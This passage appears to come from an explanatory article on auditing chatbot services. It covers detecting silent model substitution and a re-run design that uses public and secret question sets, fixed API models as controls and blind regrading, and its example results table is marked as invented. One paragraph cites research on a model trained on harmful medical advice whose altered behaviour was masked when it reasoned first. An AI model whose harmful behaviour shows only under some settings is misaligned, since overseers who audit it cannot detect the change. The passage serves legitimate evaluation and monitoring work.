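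The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The companies Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

Chatbot websites don't show these probabilities, so an auditor there has to rely on the text. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model using questions that distinguish what it knows from what other models know. It compares how often the answers differ from the expected ones with how often the same model's answers vary. Of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, the test missed 13, all of which counted as upgrades.

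A company may also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for providers that secretly do this with a cheaper model. A legitimate change, such as a new temperature, shifts all the answers a little, whereas substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. An auditor who looks only at the average could miss these answers.

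None of these methods shows whether answers have become more accurate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and a new system prompt among the possible changes. An auditor can't tell from an alarm alone which change occurred, but can use the alarm to decide when to start a new round.

### A re-run that can separate some of the causes

An auditor who plans for a re-run from the start can rule out several explanations:

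1. Write 400 questions before the first round and split them at random into a public set and a secret set of 200 each. The split makes them equally difficult on average. Add a date to any question whose answer may change.
2. In each round, ask both sets through the live interface, with three runs per question spread over several accounts.
3. At the same time, put both sets to a dated API model, meaning a fixed version that the company promises not to change. Do this once with web search on and once with it off.
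4. For each round, write another 200 fresh questions about recent events.
5. After the second round, mix the answers from both rounds in random order and have the new grader mark them all without knowing which round they came from. Grade each answer against the reference answer that was correct on the day of the run.

Asking the 600 questions on the live interface takes 1,800 prompts per language in each round, or about 36 hours at 150 prompts every three hours. The browser software that Wang and colleagues used for their interface tests could send the prompts.

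The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Questions and system | Grading | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public set, live interface | Each round's own grader | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Public set, live interface | New grader for both | 73% | 90% | +17 |
| Secret set, live interface | New grader for both | 73% | 82% | +9 |
| Secret set, dated model with search | New grader for both | 71% | 76% | +5 |
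| Secret set, dated model without search | New grader for both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Fresh questions, live interface | New grader for both | 72% | 77% | +5 |

#### The grader

The new grader scores the old answers at 73% instead of 70%, so three of the 20 points come from more lenient grading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a judge's errors cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. The paper studies traits such as obedience to harmful requests, but the argument also applies to factual accuracy. As in the comparison of two languages, a judge with constant error rates can shrink a real difference but can't create one. The argument fails if the new model's style affects the judge. If a chatbot starts to write longer answers and the judge overlooks more errors in them, the measured accuracy rises. People should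 therefore check a sample of answers from each round.

#### The public questions

On the live interface, the public set gained eight points more than the secret one. The company may have corrected the chatbot's answers to the published questions or trained it on them, or the chatbot may have found web pages that discuss them. The size of this effect is hard to predict. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles about those claims, and several models gave misinformation both times.

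The secret set is hidden from the public but not from the company, which receives every question as soon as the auditor asks it and could look up the audit's accounts in its records. To limit this risk, the auditor can replace part of the set after each round and move the used questions to the public set.

#### The web and the model

Without search, the dated model's score didn't change. This is a version of what Kaplan calls a null test, in which comparing a model with itself should show no difference. If the score had changed, the auditor would first have had to suspect the test software or an unannounced change to the supposedly fixed model.

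With search on, the same model gained five points, so the search results must have improved. Either the web had better pages or the company had improved its search software. Saved copies of the cited pages can help show which. If the model found the right answer on a page that already existed in the first round, better search software is more likely.

The live interface gained four points more than the dated model on the same secret questions. That gap combines the effects of a new model, new hidden instructions, different routing and any difference between website search and API search. No outside test can fully separate these effects.

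Kaplan found that a model's reasoning setting can hide a change in the model. One model he had trained on harmful medical advice gave almost normal answers when it reasoned first, but not when reasoning was turned off. Both rounds of the audit should therefore use the same reasoning setting, or test the chatbot with and without reasoning.

#### The fresh questions

If a secret question asks about a three-day-old event in the first round, that event is three months old by the second, and there may be many more pages about it. The chatbot can therefore score higher on the secret questions without getting better at handling news. Fresh questions avoid this problem, and the chatbot can't have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues used the newest programming problems they could find for the same reason.

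The difficulty of new questions about recent events is hard to control. An auditor can't measure it with a fixed model that lacks search, because that model knows nothing about events after its training. The auditor can instead keep the mix of topics and question types constant, and ask about events that are equally recent at the time of each run and that a similar number of news outlets have covered.

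#### How certain are the differences?

Using the variances from the earlier examples, the standard error of a change on either fixed set is 1.7 points if we only care about those particular questions, so the five-point gain from search is unlikely to be chance. The eight-point difference between the public and secret sets is also statistically significant, although its standard error is 3.2 points because the two sets contain different questions and an update may help some more than others.

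The remaining four points could be luck, since their standard error is 2.4 points. The five-point gain on the fresh questions could also be luck, since its standard error is 3.9 points. This audit could therefore report a 20-point improvement on its public questions without firm evidence that the company's model had got better.

Companies also retire dated models, sometimes within months. An open-weight model run on the auditor's own computer is a safer control for the grader and the test software, but it can't show how the company's search changed. To find out when a change happened, the auditor can ask the live chatbot 20 of the secret questions every day between rounds, preferably ones it gets right only some of the time. If the answers shift on the day the company announces a new model, the new model is the most likely cause, though the company may also have changed the hidden instructions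 that day.
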